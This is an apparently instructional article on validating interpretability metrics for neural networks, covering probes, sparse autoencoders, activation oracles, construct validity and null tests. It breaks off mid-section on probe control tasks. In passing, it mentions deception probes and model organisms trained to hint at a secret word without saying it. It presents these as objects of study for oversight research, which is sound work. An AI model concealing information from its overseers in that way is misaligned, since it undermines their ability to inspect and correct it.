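# Validating new interpretability metrics against known model behaviour

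## What an interpretability measure is and what validating it involves

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies what a neural network has learned and how it gets from an input to an output. Engineers design how a network learns but do not choose what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). The finished network is a very large collection of unlabelled numbers. To describe it in human terms, researchers need an interpretability measure, or metric, which is a procedure that turns those numbers into a score or a description, such as "this layer encodes which language the text is in".

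An interpretability measure nearly always returns a result, and validation tests whether that result means what the measure's inventor thinks it means. For example, a classifier that seems to detect parts of speech inside a network may instead be detecting how common each word is, because the two are correlated. To rule out mistakes like this, researchers state exactly what the measure should capture, run it where there is nothing to find, compare it with older measures and repeat the measurement. They also change the thing it measures to see whether the model's behaviour changes, and check its results against facts they already know about the model.

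### One sentence on its way through a model

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) uses the same sentence with Gemma-3-4B-it, a small Google model whose weights anyone can download. Both models complete it with "Austin".

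Gemma first cuts the text into tokens, which here are roughly the nine words and the colon. It replaces each token with a vector, a list of 2,560 numbers, and passes the vectors through 34 layers. Each layer has two parts. The attention part carries information from earlier positions to later ones, so the vector at "is" can pick up something from "Dallas". The other part, a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector that is already there. For layer 20:

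h₂₀ = h₁₉ + attention₂₀ + MLP₂₀

Here h₁₉ and h₂₀ are the vectors at one position after layers 19 and 20. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at "is" by its output matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. That gives each possible next token a score, and the model converts the scores into probabilities, with 92% for "Austin".

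An activation is the vector that the network computes at a given layer and token position. In a 34-layer network, a ten-token sentence produces 340 activations, or about 870,000 numbers. The activations change with every input, whereas the weights (the numbers set during training) stay the same.

When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a model can arrive at "Austin" in different ways. It may first infer that Dallas is in Texas and then retrieve the capital of Texas, or it may have memorised that "capital" and "Dallas" in the same sentence go with "Austin". Both processes produce the same answer, so telling them apart requires looking at the activations.

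### The main kinds of measure

A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a property from a model's activations. To build one for the property "this city is in Texas", a researcher runs the model on a few hundred sentences that name cities, saves the layer-20 activation at each city's name, and labels each one as Texas or not. The probe computes a weighted sum of the activation's 2,560 numbers plus a constant, and it learns weights that separate the two groups. The measure is the probe's accuracy on cities it has not seen. If half the cities are in Texas, guessing gets 50%. A probe that gets 95% shows that a simple formula can recover whether a city is in Texas from the activation. The model may never use that information. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, ask researchers to treat "the information is there" and "the model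 uses it" as separate claims.

A direction in activation space is a simpler object. The idea behind it is that a concept may correspond to one fixed vector, which the model adds to an activation whenever the concept is present. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, give an example from a vision model:

activation("pink ball") − activation("ball") ≈ activation("pink")

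To measure how much "pink" another image's activation contains, a researcher takes its dot product with this direction, multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. The same subtraction works on text. The average activation at Texan cities minus the average at other cities gives a candidate "Texas" direction. Not every concept can be represented as a direction, and Barez and colleagues treat this linear picture as an approximation that holds only in some settings.

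With a probe or a direction, somebody has to name the concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, does without that. It is a second, smaller network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Write x for the activation, z for the list of coefficients and x̂ for the reconstruction:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The function σ sets most of the coefficients to zero. Standard training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁, the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total size of the coefficients. The penalty pushes the SAE to reconstruct each activation from few coefficients. Each entry of z is a latent, and the matching column of W_dec is its direction. The dictionary is larger than the activation because many researchers suspect that models store more features than they have dimensions, in slightly overlapping directions (the superposition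 hypothesis). The main SAE in Chanin (2026), *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, has about 65,000 latents for a single layer of a small Gemma model. SAEs that fix the number of active latents commonly use 32 to 150 at a time.

A latent comes without a name, so researchers have a language model write one. In the pipeline that Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) describe in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, the language model sees five passages in which a feature is strongly active, with the relevant tokens marked, along with the output tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses. It returns a label of one to five words and a short elaboration. (Their features come from a transcoder, a close relative of the SAE that learns to reproduce what an MLP does to its input. The labelling works the same way.)

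To compute the auto-interpretability score, a second language model then reads the description and some new passages, and predicts which passages activate the latent. *C²R* (2026), a paper on SAE training, uses a version in which the first model writes its description from 15 samples and the second makes predictions for 15 others. If the description is "Texas" and 12 of the 15 predictions are right, the score is 80%. The score depends heavily on the mix of passages. A latent is inactive on most text, so if nearly all the test passages were inactive ones, a model that always answered "no" would score highly. A low score may mean that the latent responds to unrelated things, or that it is coherent but badly described.

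The logit lens needs no training at all. It takes an activation from a middle layer and multiplies it by the model's own output matrix, as though the remaining layers did not exist:

scores after layer 20 = output matrix × h₂₀

In practice the model's final normalisation step comes first. The result is a ranking of words for every layer. On questions like the Dallas one, Zahedi and colleagues find the state's name among the top five words at "is" from about layer 25 of 34, and the capital's name some layers later. The method assumes that a middle layer's activation is already in the format the output matrix takes as input, which may be false. Variants such as the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens therefore convert the activation to that format first.

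An activation oracle answers in sentences. It is a language model that has learned to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, use a film review as a simple case. They run the target model on the review, save a few activations, and give the oracle a prompt that contains the layer number, one placeholder token per activation and the question "Is this a positive sentiment?" The oracle never sees the review. Early in its own computation, the saved activation v goes in at its placeholder:

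h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The rescaling gives the inserted vector the same length as h, the oracle's own activation at that position, wherever v came from. Training uses about a million examples, including yes/no questions, questions about the target model's instructions, and prediction of the text before or after the saved activations.

An oracle can give a correct answer that doesn't reflect what the target model computed. Suppose it receives the activation at "Dallas" and answers "Texas" when asked about the state. The target model may have worked out the state, or the oracle may have recovered the word "Dallas" from the activation and supplied the geography itself. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls the second possibility text inversion and gives it as one reason oracles are hard to evaluate.

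A circuit is a set of components and the connections between them that are claimed to produce a behaviour together. The components can be attention heads, MLPs or learned features. For the Dallas sentence, Lindsey and colleagues propose a circuit in which "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "Texas" and "capital" features together promote "Austin". They derive it from a replacement model, a more readable approximation of Claude 3.5 Haiku with 30 million transcoder features, so the circuit is at first a hypothesis about Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. Researchers usually score a circuit by the share of the behaviour that disappears when they disable its components, or the share that remains when they disable everything else.

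### Describing a model and grading a tool

Interpretability researchers use the word "metric" for two kinds of measure. The first kind describes a model. For example, the accuracy of the Texas probe supports the claim that Gemma's layer-20 activation at a city's name contains the state that city is in. The second kind grades a tool. For example, someone who has trained two SAEs on the same layer might decide which is better by comparing their reconstruction errors or their average auto-interpretability scores over a random sample of latents.

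The same calculation can be used to describe a model or to evaluate a sparse autoencoder (SAE). A probe trained on raw activations describes the model. In sparse probing, researchers instead train the probe on only a few of the SAE's latents, perhaps one or five. High accuracy then counts in favour of the SAE, since it suggests that the SAE represents a recognisable concept with only a few latents.

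Both jobs need validation, but a bad metric does different harm in each. A wrong description misleads people who act on it, such as an auditor deciding whether a probe for deception has raised a false alarm. Wrong grades misdirect research. Chanin describes SAE design as advancing through small comparisons on standard scores, with later work building on the winning variant. If the scores rank SAEs badly, researchers put effort into changes that only look like improvements and overlook real ones.

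Grading is also difficult because tools with overlapping uses are scored on different measures. Barez and colleagues observe that researchers judge SAEs by reconstruction error and sparsity, circuits by how much behaviour they recover, and steering vectors (directions that researchers add to activations to change what a model does) by the size of the change. All three can be used to steer a model, but researchers can't tell from the usual scores which does it best.

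### Why nobody has the answer key

The true features of a language model are unknown. For example, training adjusted Gemma's weights until it predicted text well, and nobody chose or recorded the intermediate quantities it came to rely on. As Chanin says of SAEs, researchers cannot directly tell how well a tool has found the true features, so they use proxy scores. In the theory of Klindt and colleagues, an interpretability metric likewise stands in for latent variables that nobody can observe. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports that reliable ground-truth explanations are also lacking for images.

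A description can be plausible without being correct. "Texas" looks right as the middle step in the Dallas sentence because a person would go through Texas, but this doesn't show that the network does. A network may also work with concepts for which people have no word, and a measure that favours familiar-sounding descriptions will miss or mislabel them. Psychologists have a similar problem with traits such as anxiety, which nobody can observe directly. They use the term "construct validity" for how far the evidence supports reading a score as a measurement of the intended property.

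Some useful checks don't require knowing the correct answer. A researcher can run the measure on a network with random weights, or run it twice and see whether the score changes. A measure that fails such a check has a serious problem, but passing is only limited evidence that it is valid. As Chanin notes, an arbitrary function of an SAE's latents could be perfectly repeatable and distinguish between different SAEs while having nothing to do with their quality.

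### Four substitutes for the answer key

Stronger evidence requires ground truth, which is a fact about a model's features, algorithm or behaviour that researchers know independently of the measure they are testing. They get it from four kinds of source.

- Synthetic activations with known features: the researcher generates vectors by adding up chosen directions, and so knows every feature that exists and which ones went into each vector.
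- Networks built to run a known algorithm: the builder knows each step of the computation and where in the network it takes place.
- Models trained to have a known behaviour, often under the name "model organisms": the tester knows what the model does or conceals.
- Ordinary behaviour established by experiment: repeated runs on varied inputs show what a model does, and under what conditions, without anyone having planted it.

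The artificial cases offer the most complete knowledge, but they differ a lot from a real language model. Some measures cannot run on them at all. For example, an auto-interpretability score requires passages of text, which synthetic vectors don't have.

A measure can also be tested on a real language model trained to show a particular behaviour, though this leaves a gap in what the tester knows. Karvonen and colleagues test their oracles on models that give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. The tester knows the word but not whether it is present in the particular activations that the oracle receives. If the oracle fails to name the word, the oracle may be at fault, or the word may not have been there to read.

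A model's ordinary behaviour is closest to what people want to understand, but it provides the least evidence about the model's internals. Experiments can establish that a model answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and "Sacramento" when asked the same about Oakland. A measure that predicts different answers is wrong, but one that predicts both correctly could still be wrong about whether the model identified the state as an intermediate step.

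## Defining what a measure captures and what makes it interpretable

The Texas probe's score could track where a city is, how common its name is, or whether the sentence mentions Texas. A researcher has to choose one interpretation before testing the probe, because an experiment that refutes one may not refute the others. Psychologists have argued since the 1950s about how to state and test claims about what a score measures, and AI researchers have begun to borrow from their work.

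### Meaning from a network of predictions

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, developed construct validity for cases in which no outside standard settles what a test measures. An employer can check a test meant to predict job performance against actual performance, but a psychologist who wants to measure anxiety has no such standard, because a psychiatrist's rating is also a fallible measure. Cronbach and Meehl therefore define a construct by the system of laws in which it occurs, which they call a nomological network. These laws can link constructs to observations ("anxious people sweat when they face failure"), constructs to each other, or observations to each other, but at least some must involve observations. A test gains support when the network's predictions hold.

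Their example is an imaginary test X, which supposedly measures proneness to anxiety. Scores on X correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam, but that result also fits the explanation that X measures academic ambition. In further studies, X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, 0.55 with how much painful electric shocks impair thinking, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. Its negligible correlations with social class, vocational aims and values matter just as much, because a test of ambition would probably correlate with them.

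Cronbach and Meehl show how to put rough bounds on how valid a test is. The square of a correlation gives the share of variation that two scores have in common. If a creativity test correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, and creativity by definition has nothing to do with knowledge, then at least 16% of the test's reliable variation is irrelevant. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that calls for some creativity, then tentatively at least 36% is relevant, which puts the relevant share between 36% and 84%. Similarly, if a deception probe's scores correlate 0.40 with passage length, at least 16% of the variation in those scores is unrelated to deception, unless longer passages really are more deceptive.

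A measure can also become more reliable than the standard first used to validate it. People originally trusted the thermometer because it roughly agreed with how hot things felt. Its readings then proved steadier than touch, different observers agreed on them, and physicists developed a theory of heat that explained them. Today nobody would discard a thermometer because a room felt warmer than it read. Much interpretability research uses human judgement as people once used touch, so disagreement with human raters does not necessarily invalidate a new measure. But the measure would then need the other kinds of support that the thermometer had.

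This approach is weakest when a prediction fails. The fault may lie in the test, in the measure it was supposed to agree with, or in the theory of the construct, and the test's inventor can always blame the measure or the theory. Cronbach and Meehl's safeguard is to require researchers to publish their nomological network in enough detail for others to reject it, and to give up their claim if negative results keep coming. However, according to Schimmack's *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, few researchers use these networks to quantify validity, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

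### Existence and cause

In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) define a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Under this definition, correlations with other attributes are irrelevant to validity, and validation research should examine how the attribute affects the scores.

The two views lead to different responses when two properties nearly always occur together. Suppose that Texan cities mostly appear in sentences that also contain the word "Texas". A probe that responds only to that word will have nearly the same correlations as a true location probe. A follower of Cronbach and Meehl would look for further observations in which one property occurs without the other. A follower of Borsboom and colleagues would say that the probe was never valid for location, however good its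 correlations, because location did not cause the changes in its score.

Under the nomological view, validating the Texas probe requires a list of relations that should and should not appear. Under the causal view, it requires evidence that the model has some internal state corresponding to "this city is in Texas", and that changing only this state changes the score. Psychologists can rarely make such a change in a person, but it is much easier in a neural network because a researcher can edit the text or the activation directly.

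The causal definition covers what causes the score but not what the state goes on to affect, and interpretability researchers usually want to know both. A network could have a "Texas" state that reliably changes the probe's score but has no effect on any of the model's answers.

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, sides with Cronbach and Meehl on language models. Freiesleben argues that it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute, as opposed to behaving in ways that resemble human reasoning. Interpretability research has so far found mechanisms mainly for narrow things, such as a location, the Golden Gate Bridge or addition. This objection is strong against a score for "deception" or "meaningfulness" but weaker against many interpretability measures, because a latent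 for Texas is the sort of narrow thing researchers have found. Freiesleben also points out that a causal structure, if one exists, will produce systematic correlations. A measure that fails the nomological test is therefore suspect on both the nomological and the causal view, and the correlations are usually easier to check first.

### Three readings of "interpretable"

Some measures are supposed to capture interpretability itself, and for these the construct is especially slippery. Take an SAE latent with the label "Texas". Someone who calls it interpretable might mean any of three things:

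- People can name what it responds to. It is active on passages about Texas and on little else.
- The model uses what the label names. If the latent is active, later layers treat the text as being about Texas.
- Knowing about it helps someone predict behaviour. A person who sees that the latent is active can guess the model's answer better than a person who doesn't.

The auto-interpretability score addresses only the first reading. Most of the early work on images also addressed only that reading, since people can see at a glance what a unit seems to respond to in an image.

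### Naming what a unit responds to

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) scored the individual units of image networks by comparing them with a dictionary of labelled concepts. They combined several existing data sets into one, called Broden, in which people had marked the pixels belonging to objects, parts, materials, textures, scenes and colours. A unit in a convolutional network produces a coarse grid of responses for each image, with higher values where the pattern it detects appears, and the method turns this grid into a score.

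1. For each unit k, find the level T that its response exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the whole data set.
2. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image, and mark every pixel where the response reaches T. Call this set of pixels M.
3. For each concept c, take the set L of pixels that people labelled with it, and compute the overlap:

IoU(k, c) = Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|

The sums run over all images that have labels of the relevant kind. IoU, or intersection over union, is 1 if the two sets match exactly and 0 if they do not overlap. Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector for a concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04, and label the unit with the concept that has the highest IoU. A layer's score is the number of different concepts that have a detector.

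An overlap of 0.04 is a low threshold. If the unit's marked area and the labelled area each cover 1,000 pixels, 80 shared pixels are enough, since 80/1,920 is about 0.042. The unit then misses 92% of the concept. The cut-off in the first step is partly responsible for such low overlap. If a concept covers 5% of the pixels, a unit that marks 0.5% of them cannot score much above 0.1 even when every marked pixel is correct. Bau and colleagues found that other thresholds change how many detectors each network has but not how the networks rank, which supports using the score for comparisons more than it supports reading "lamp detector" literally.

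Paid raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk checked the labels that the method gave to units in a version of AlexNet, an early image classifier, trained to recognise scenes. For each unit, a rater saw 15 images with the most strongly activating patches highlighted and decided whether a given phrase described most of those patches. Some phrases came from the method and others from people who had labelled the same units in an earlier study.

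| Layer | Units where raters accepted the earlier human label | A second group accepts the human label | Raters accept the Network Dissection label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The percentages cover only units that people had already labelled convincingly, so 71% is not the success rate for the whole fifth layer. The first layer's figure is low because its units respond to fine colours and textures, and Broden has few concepts of that kind. A low score can therefore mean either that a unit has no clear meaning or that Broden lacks the concept it responds to. Bau and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity, which affects any measure that chooses from a fixed list of concepts.

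### A machine in place of human judges

A fixed list is unnecessary if all one wants to know is whether a unit's favourite images have something in common. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, propose an interpretability index on this basis. For a direction u in activation space, they take the five images with the highest activation and average the similarity of every pair:

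II(u) = average of sim(xⱼ, xₖ) over the top five images

The similarity function can compare colours or class labels. The main version uses LPIPS, which compares the responses of another image network and is meant to approximate how alike two pictures look to people.

The human standard came from a large experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), which cost about $12,000. It used psychophysics, the experimental study of how physical stimuli relate to what people perceive. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that barely activated it, then picked which of two new images would also activate it strongly. The more often participants chose correctly, the more interpretable the unit.

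Klindt and colleagues gave the same choices to a simple program, which picks whichever new image is closest to any of the nine strong ones. They measured how well its choices matched the human ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement peaked at 0.71 in the early layers of a ResNet50 image network and was lower in later layers. They conclude that the index is a good first proxy for human perception in early layers, and restrict the rest of their analysis to one early layer.

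This evidence is less directly related to the index than it appears. It compares people's choices between two images with the program's, whereas the index is the average similarity among five images. Klindt and colleagues considered using the program's accuracy as their measure but rejected it, partly because it was often at its maximum and so could not be used to distinguish directions. The human data also concern a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, while the later analysis concerns the same architecture trained on CIFAR-10, which has small images in ten classes.

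Klindt and colleagues use the index to rank methods for finding directions, and report a mean of −0.0159 for their own clustering method against −0.0188 for the best sparse autoencoder. The units are arbitrary, so someone would have to run the human experiment on those directions to find out whether a person would notice the difference. The index would also, by design, undervalue units that respond to related things that look different. For example, a unit that responds to anything found in a kitchen could be easy to name, even though kettles and floor tiles look nothing alike.

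### Using what the label names

An experiment in *Network Dissection* gives a reason to doubt that a network works by means of a particular unit, even if the unit passes every test of this sort and people agree on its label. Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation Q to the 256 units of AlexNet's fifth layer, so that each new unit was a mixture of all the old ones. The rotation loses no information, so if the next layer first undoes it by multiplying by the transpose of Q, the network gives exactly the same output for every image. Yet the rotation reduced the number of different concepts with a detector by 80%.

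The score measures how neatly the layer's information divides among single units. It cannot be measuring the information itself or the network's skill, because both stayed the same when the score dropped. Bau and colleagues take the drop as evidence that training favours the original units over random mixtures of them, which seems right, but the drop does not show how important any particular unit is.

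Morcos and colleagues (2018) tested whether a unit's class selectivity predicts its importance to the network. Selectivity is high when a unit responds much more strongly to one class of image, such as cats, than to others. Highly selective units are the easiest to name, but they are not necessarily more important. According to *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026), the researchers ablated whole units and single directions, and concluded that selectivity does not predict how much a unit contributes to generalisation, meaning performance on images the network has not seen.

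Nameable units can still be useful. Hu and colleagues describe selectivity as "sometimes" a poor predictor, and cite a 2020 study by Bau and colleagues in which changing nameable units did alter a network's behaviour. Zhou and colleagues measured the effect of removing units on each class, and found that a few units dominate the accuracy of particular classes. The two sets of results are compatible because a unit's importance depends on which behaviour the researcher measures. If removing a unit lowers accuracy by 50 percentage points on just one of a thousand equally common classes, overall accuracy drops by only 0.05 points.

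Redundancy also makes ablation results harder to interpret. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes a language model with readable units, one of which separates function words (like "the") from content words (like "house"). Ablating that unit's output changed the next-token predictions by less than 0.001 nats, a negligible amount. The paper attributes this to training, which spreads each feature over many units so that no single one is necessary, and recommends removing the feature's whole direction instead. If that is correct, experiments that remove one unit at a time will understate how much models use the concepts that people can name. A null result from a single ablation is therefore weak evidence about whether a model uses a feature. Claims about use need a named behaviour and an intervention that reaches every copy of the feature.

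### Predicting what the model will do

The third reading is the easiest to turn into a number. Barez and colleagues define the utility of an explanation as the improvement in people's predictions of a model's behaviour on new inputs:

utility = P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

If people guess a model's answers correctly 60% of the time unaided and 75% of the time with an explanation, the explanation's utility is 0.15. The comparison with unaided people is essential because much of what a model does is easy to guess. Participants in Zimmermann's experiment also made predictions, but they predicted one unit's response rather than the network's output, so the experiment belongs with naming.

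A measure can identify latents that help an observer predict the model's behaviour but that the model does not use. An observer may be able to predict from an active "Texas" latent that the model is about to answer "Austin", even if the model relies on some other latent that is active at the same time. Sometimes a component does control the answer, but nobody can describe it in a way that helps an observer. Prediction alone may be enough for someone who only wants an early warning of bad behaviour, but an engineer who wants to fix the behaviour by editing the latent also needs the model to rely on that latent. Studies that test whether explanations help people are expensive, and Barez and colleagues note that the participants' expertise can distort the results, since an explanation that is clear to an interpretability researcher may be opaque to a doctor.

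### Frameworks from 2025 and 2026

Several recent proposals try to turn these ideas into a procedure, mostly for benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks for testing what a model can do. Benchmarks have the same weakness, because researchers turn a score on a set of puzzles into a claim about "reasoning". For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They found recurring problems in how benchmark designers define what they are measuring, choose tasks and compute scores, and they make eight recommendations. The review does not cover interpretability measures, but these come from the same research community and have had less scrutiny of this kind.

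Freiesleben sets out four steps. Researchers first write down the nomological network for a capability, including the tasks that make it up and the other capabilities it should and should not correlate with. They then build a test for each task, check whether scores across many models show the expected pattern, and resolve any conflict between the pattern and the theory. For reasoning, Freiesleben suggests starting from an established theory of human abilities, in which reasoning correlates with working memory. When data and theory conflict, researchers should usually suspect the benchmark first, because benchmark design is still immature.

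Network Dissection does fairly well by this procedure. Its construct implied that colours and textures should dominate the early layers and objects the later ones, that human raters should accept the labels, and that a random rotation should reduce the score if single units are special. Each prediction could have failed. But the procedure helps less when no established theory exists for a measure. Psychologists have a century of data on how reasoning relates to memory, but nobody has comparable data on SAE latents. An interpretability researcher who writes the predictions from scratch can easily choose ones that the measure is bound to satisfy.

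In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) start with the claim rather than the measure. They distinguish a criterion, which one can observe directly, from a construct, which one cannot. Accuracy on olympiad mathematics problems and accuracy on textbook algebra are both criteria, while human-level mathematical reasoning is a construct. The further a claim goes beyond what was measured, the more evidence it needs, so a measure that fails for an ambitious claim can still be good for a modest one.

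The evidence for the interpretability index supports the claim that a similarity program's output agrees moderately with people's judgments about units in the early layers of one network. It gives some support to the claim that units with a high index in those layers are easier for people to understand. It provides little evidence on whether clustering finds more interpretable directions than sparse autoencoders do, which is the claim that would matter most to other researchers.

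Barez and colleagues have a framework specifically for interpretability, with five dimensions:

- attribution faithfulness: whether a method's importance scores match the effects of intervening;
- completeness: how much of the behaviour the explanation covers;
- stability: whether the result survives a new random seed, different settings or a paraphrased input;
- causal validity: whether the components are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour;
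- human interpretability: whether people can understand and use the explanation.

Barez and colleagues want researchers to report all five scores, including the bad ones, and to compare every method with simple baselines such as random directions. This would stop people from presenting a good score on one reading of "interpretable" as though it covered the others. Both image measures above, for example, address only part of the fifth dimension. They concede that their formulas are not the only reasonable ones, that thresholds for success may be arbitrary, and that measuring everything may be impractical for large studies. The five scores also do not determine which concept a set of components represents. A set could be stable, complete and causally necessary for answering "Austin" and still be wrongly labelled "Texas" when it represents "southern United States".

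### How the definition decides which score is right

Two reasonable scores can rank measures in opposite orders, even for a single concept. Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Standard Interpretable Model* that the meaning of a graded concept lies in its ordering. A model can give an apple a size of 1.3 or 13, as long as it gives a larger apple a higher number. They therefore count violations, which are pairs of inputs that a person and the model put in opposite orders.

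This differs from average error. Suppose, for example, that people give three objects sizes of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. Model A gives them 1.1, 1.0 and 1.2, so its average error is 0.07, but it swaps the first two objects. Model B puts the objects in the right order with sizes of 2, 4 and 6, even though its average error is 2.9.

Barbiero and colleagues found the same split in an experiment with artificial data. They assigned concept scores to points at random and compared three models: an ordinary network trained to minimise the average error, the same network with a penalty for ordering violations, and a model whose structure enforced the order. The ordinary network had the lowest average error but the most violations, while the model with the built-in order had the fewest violations.

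They conclude that average error is a poor proxy for interpretability, but the experiment supports only the narrower claim that average error can mislead badly when ordering matters most. Each model did well on what its designers had built it to do, and the data were a toy case with random scores. Someone who needs calibrated values, such as an auditor who must act whenever a risk score passes 0.9, would be right to prefer the lower error. The definition of the construct determines which score to use, so the researcher needs to choose before seeing which one makes the measure look better.

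The ordering test is also useful on real models. Barbiero and colleagues made copies of an image of a handwritten digit, with more and more red in them, and tested whether three vision-language models (which take both images and text) could rank the copies by redness. The models' rankings mostly disagreed with one another and were far from the true order. Two of the models, Moondream2 and Qwen2, sometimes changed their answer when the same two images swapped places. But when the researchers matched Moondream2's internal image representations to a graded series of reference images, they recovered the order perfectly. This means the model's representations contained the information needed to rank the images, and asking the model in words was a bad way to measure it.

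### A construct definition that could fail

Here is what a definition might look like for the Texas probe in Gemma-3-4B-it. The measure is the probe's score on the layer-20 activation at a city's name. The construct is the degree to which that activation represents the city as being in Texas, in a form that the model uses to answer questions about the city's state. The definition commits the researcher to the second reading of "interpretable", and it leads to predictions with thresholds that the researcher sets in advance:

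1. On cities that the probe has not seen, with Texan and other names equally common in ordinary text, it classifies at least 80% correctly. Accuracy near 50% would mean that it had learned how common names are.
2. Texas has towns called Paris, Dublin and Odessa. The score at "Paris" is higher in "We drove across Texas to Paris" than in "We drove across France to Paris", and the same holds for at least nine in ten such pairs. Equal scores would mean that the probe recognises names and not places. (The clue has to come first, because Gemma's activation at a word cannot depend on later words.)
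3. The score stays low at "Denver" in "We left Texas and moved to Denver". A high score would mean that the probe responds to the word "Texas" nearby, which would also explain a success on the second prediction.
4. Shifting the activation at "Dallas" along the probe's direction, towards the values typical of other states, makes "Austin" less likely as the capital. It hardly changes the model's answer about which country Dallas is in, and a random shift of the same size has much less effect on either.
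5. Some Texan towns will get low scores. The model names the wrong state capital more often for those towns than for high-scoring ones of similar size.

If the first three predictions hold and the fourth fails, the researcher could make the narrower claim that a city's location is recoverable from the activation. That may well be true and worth reporting, but it is a different claim from the original one. The fourth prediction could also fail because the model had already copied the information to later positions by layer 20, which the researcher could check by repeating the shift at an earlier layer.

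## Testing a measure where there is nothing to find

Because the Texas probe takes 2,560 numbers as input and learns from only a few hundred sentences, some weighted sum of those numbers will almost always separate the sentences according to their labels, whatever the labels are. If a researcher labelled each city by tossing a coin, the probe could still get 100% on the sentences it learned from, so a perfect score on those sentences is no evidence that the activations represent Texas.

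The coin-toss experiment is a null test. The researcher runs a measure where the claimed structure is absent, and a real score has to beat the result. A researcher can remove three main things, and each version of the test leaves others in place.

| Removed | How | Still present |
|---|---|---|
| The labels | Train the probe or network on random labels | The inputs, and the learner's ability to memorise |
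| The model's training | Replace the model's weights with random numbers | The architecture and the structure of the input |
| The learned part of the tool | Fix some of an SAE's weights at random values | The trained model's activations, and the rest of the SAE |

The last column affects how to read the result. A transformer with random weights has learned nothing about Texas, but the word "Dallas" still enters it as a distinctive vector. A measure that responds to that vector will score above chance for a valid reason.

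### Saliency maps that did not depend on the model

The best-known null test in interpretability comes from image classifiers. A saliency map marks the pixels that supposedly mattered most to the network's answer. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which is how much the score S for a class changes when each pixel of the image x changes slightly:

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

By 2018, researchers had proposed many saliency methods, often guided by how good the maps looked. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared a trained network's maps with the maps it produced after they replaced its weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. If a map reflects what the network learned, randomizing the weights should change the map drastically.

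Maps from plain gradients and from GradCAM, which works from the last convolutional layer, changed when the weights were randomised. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients during the backward pass, gave almost the same map even when every weight was random. In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of them. These networks could only guess on new images, yet guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of each digit.

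Edges look important to people, so a saliency map that highlights them can look right even if it doesn't depend on the model. An ordinary edge detector, which uses no network, produces very similar pictures. Adebayo and colleagues also analysed a one-layer convolutional network and found that the gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby units are active. The pattern of active units changes wherever the image has an edge, so edges show up in the map even if the filter is random.

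For some methods, the result depended on how the researchers compared the maps. When they multiplied the gradient by the input, a bird was still recognisable in the map after they had randomised several blocks of layers. The ranking of pixels by absolute value also stayed similar, but when they kept the signs, the correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost immediately. Any pixel with a value of zero stays at zero in the product, whatever the weights, so the outline of a digit on a black background always remains.

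The choice of images matters too. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another the shape. Guided backpropagation passed the test on these images, since its maps highlighted whichever object determined the label and differed visibly from those of a random network. When an image contains only one object, a map has little else to highlight, which probably made the original test harder to pass. Guided backpropagation evidently carries some information about the model, though the original test correctly showed that this information isn't visible in the usual pictures.

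### Control tasks and selectivity

For probes, the standard null test removes the labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. Their control task gives every distinct word one random tag out of the 45 real ones and keeps it everywhere. "Dog" might always count as a preposition, for example. They drew the tags in roughly their real proportions, so that neither task was easier to guess. Because the tags are arbitrary, a probe can only do well by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They then define:

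selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

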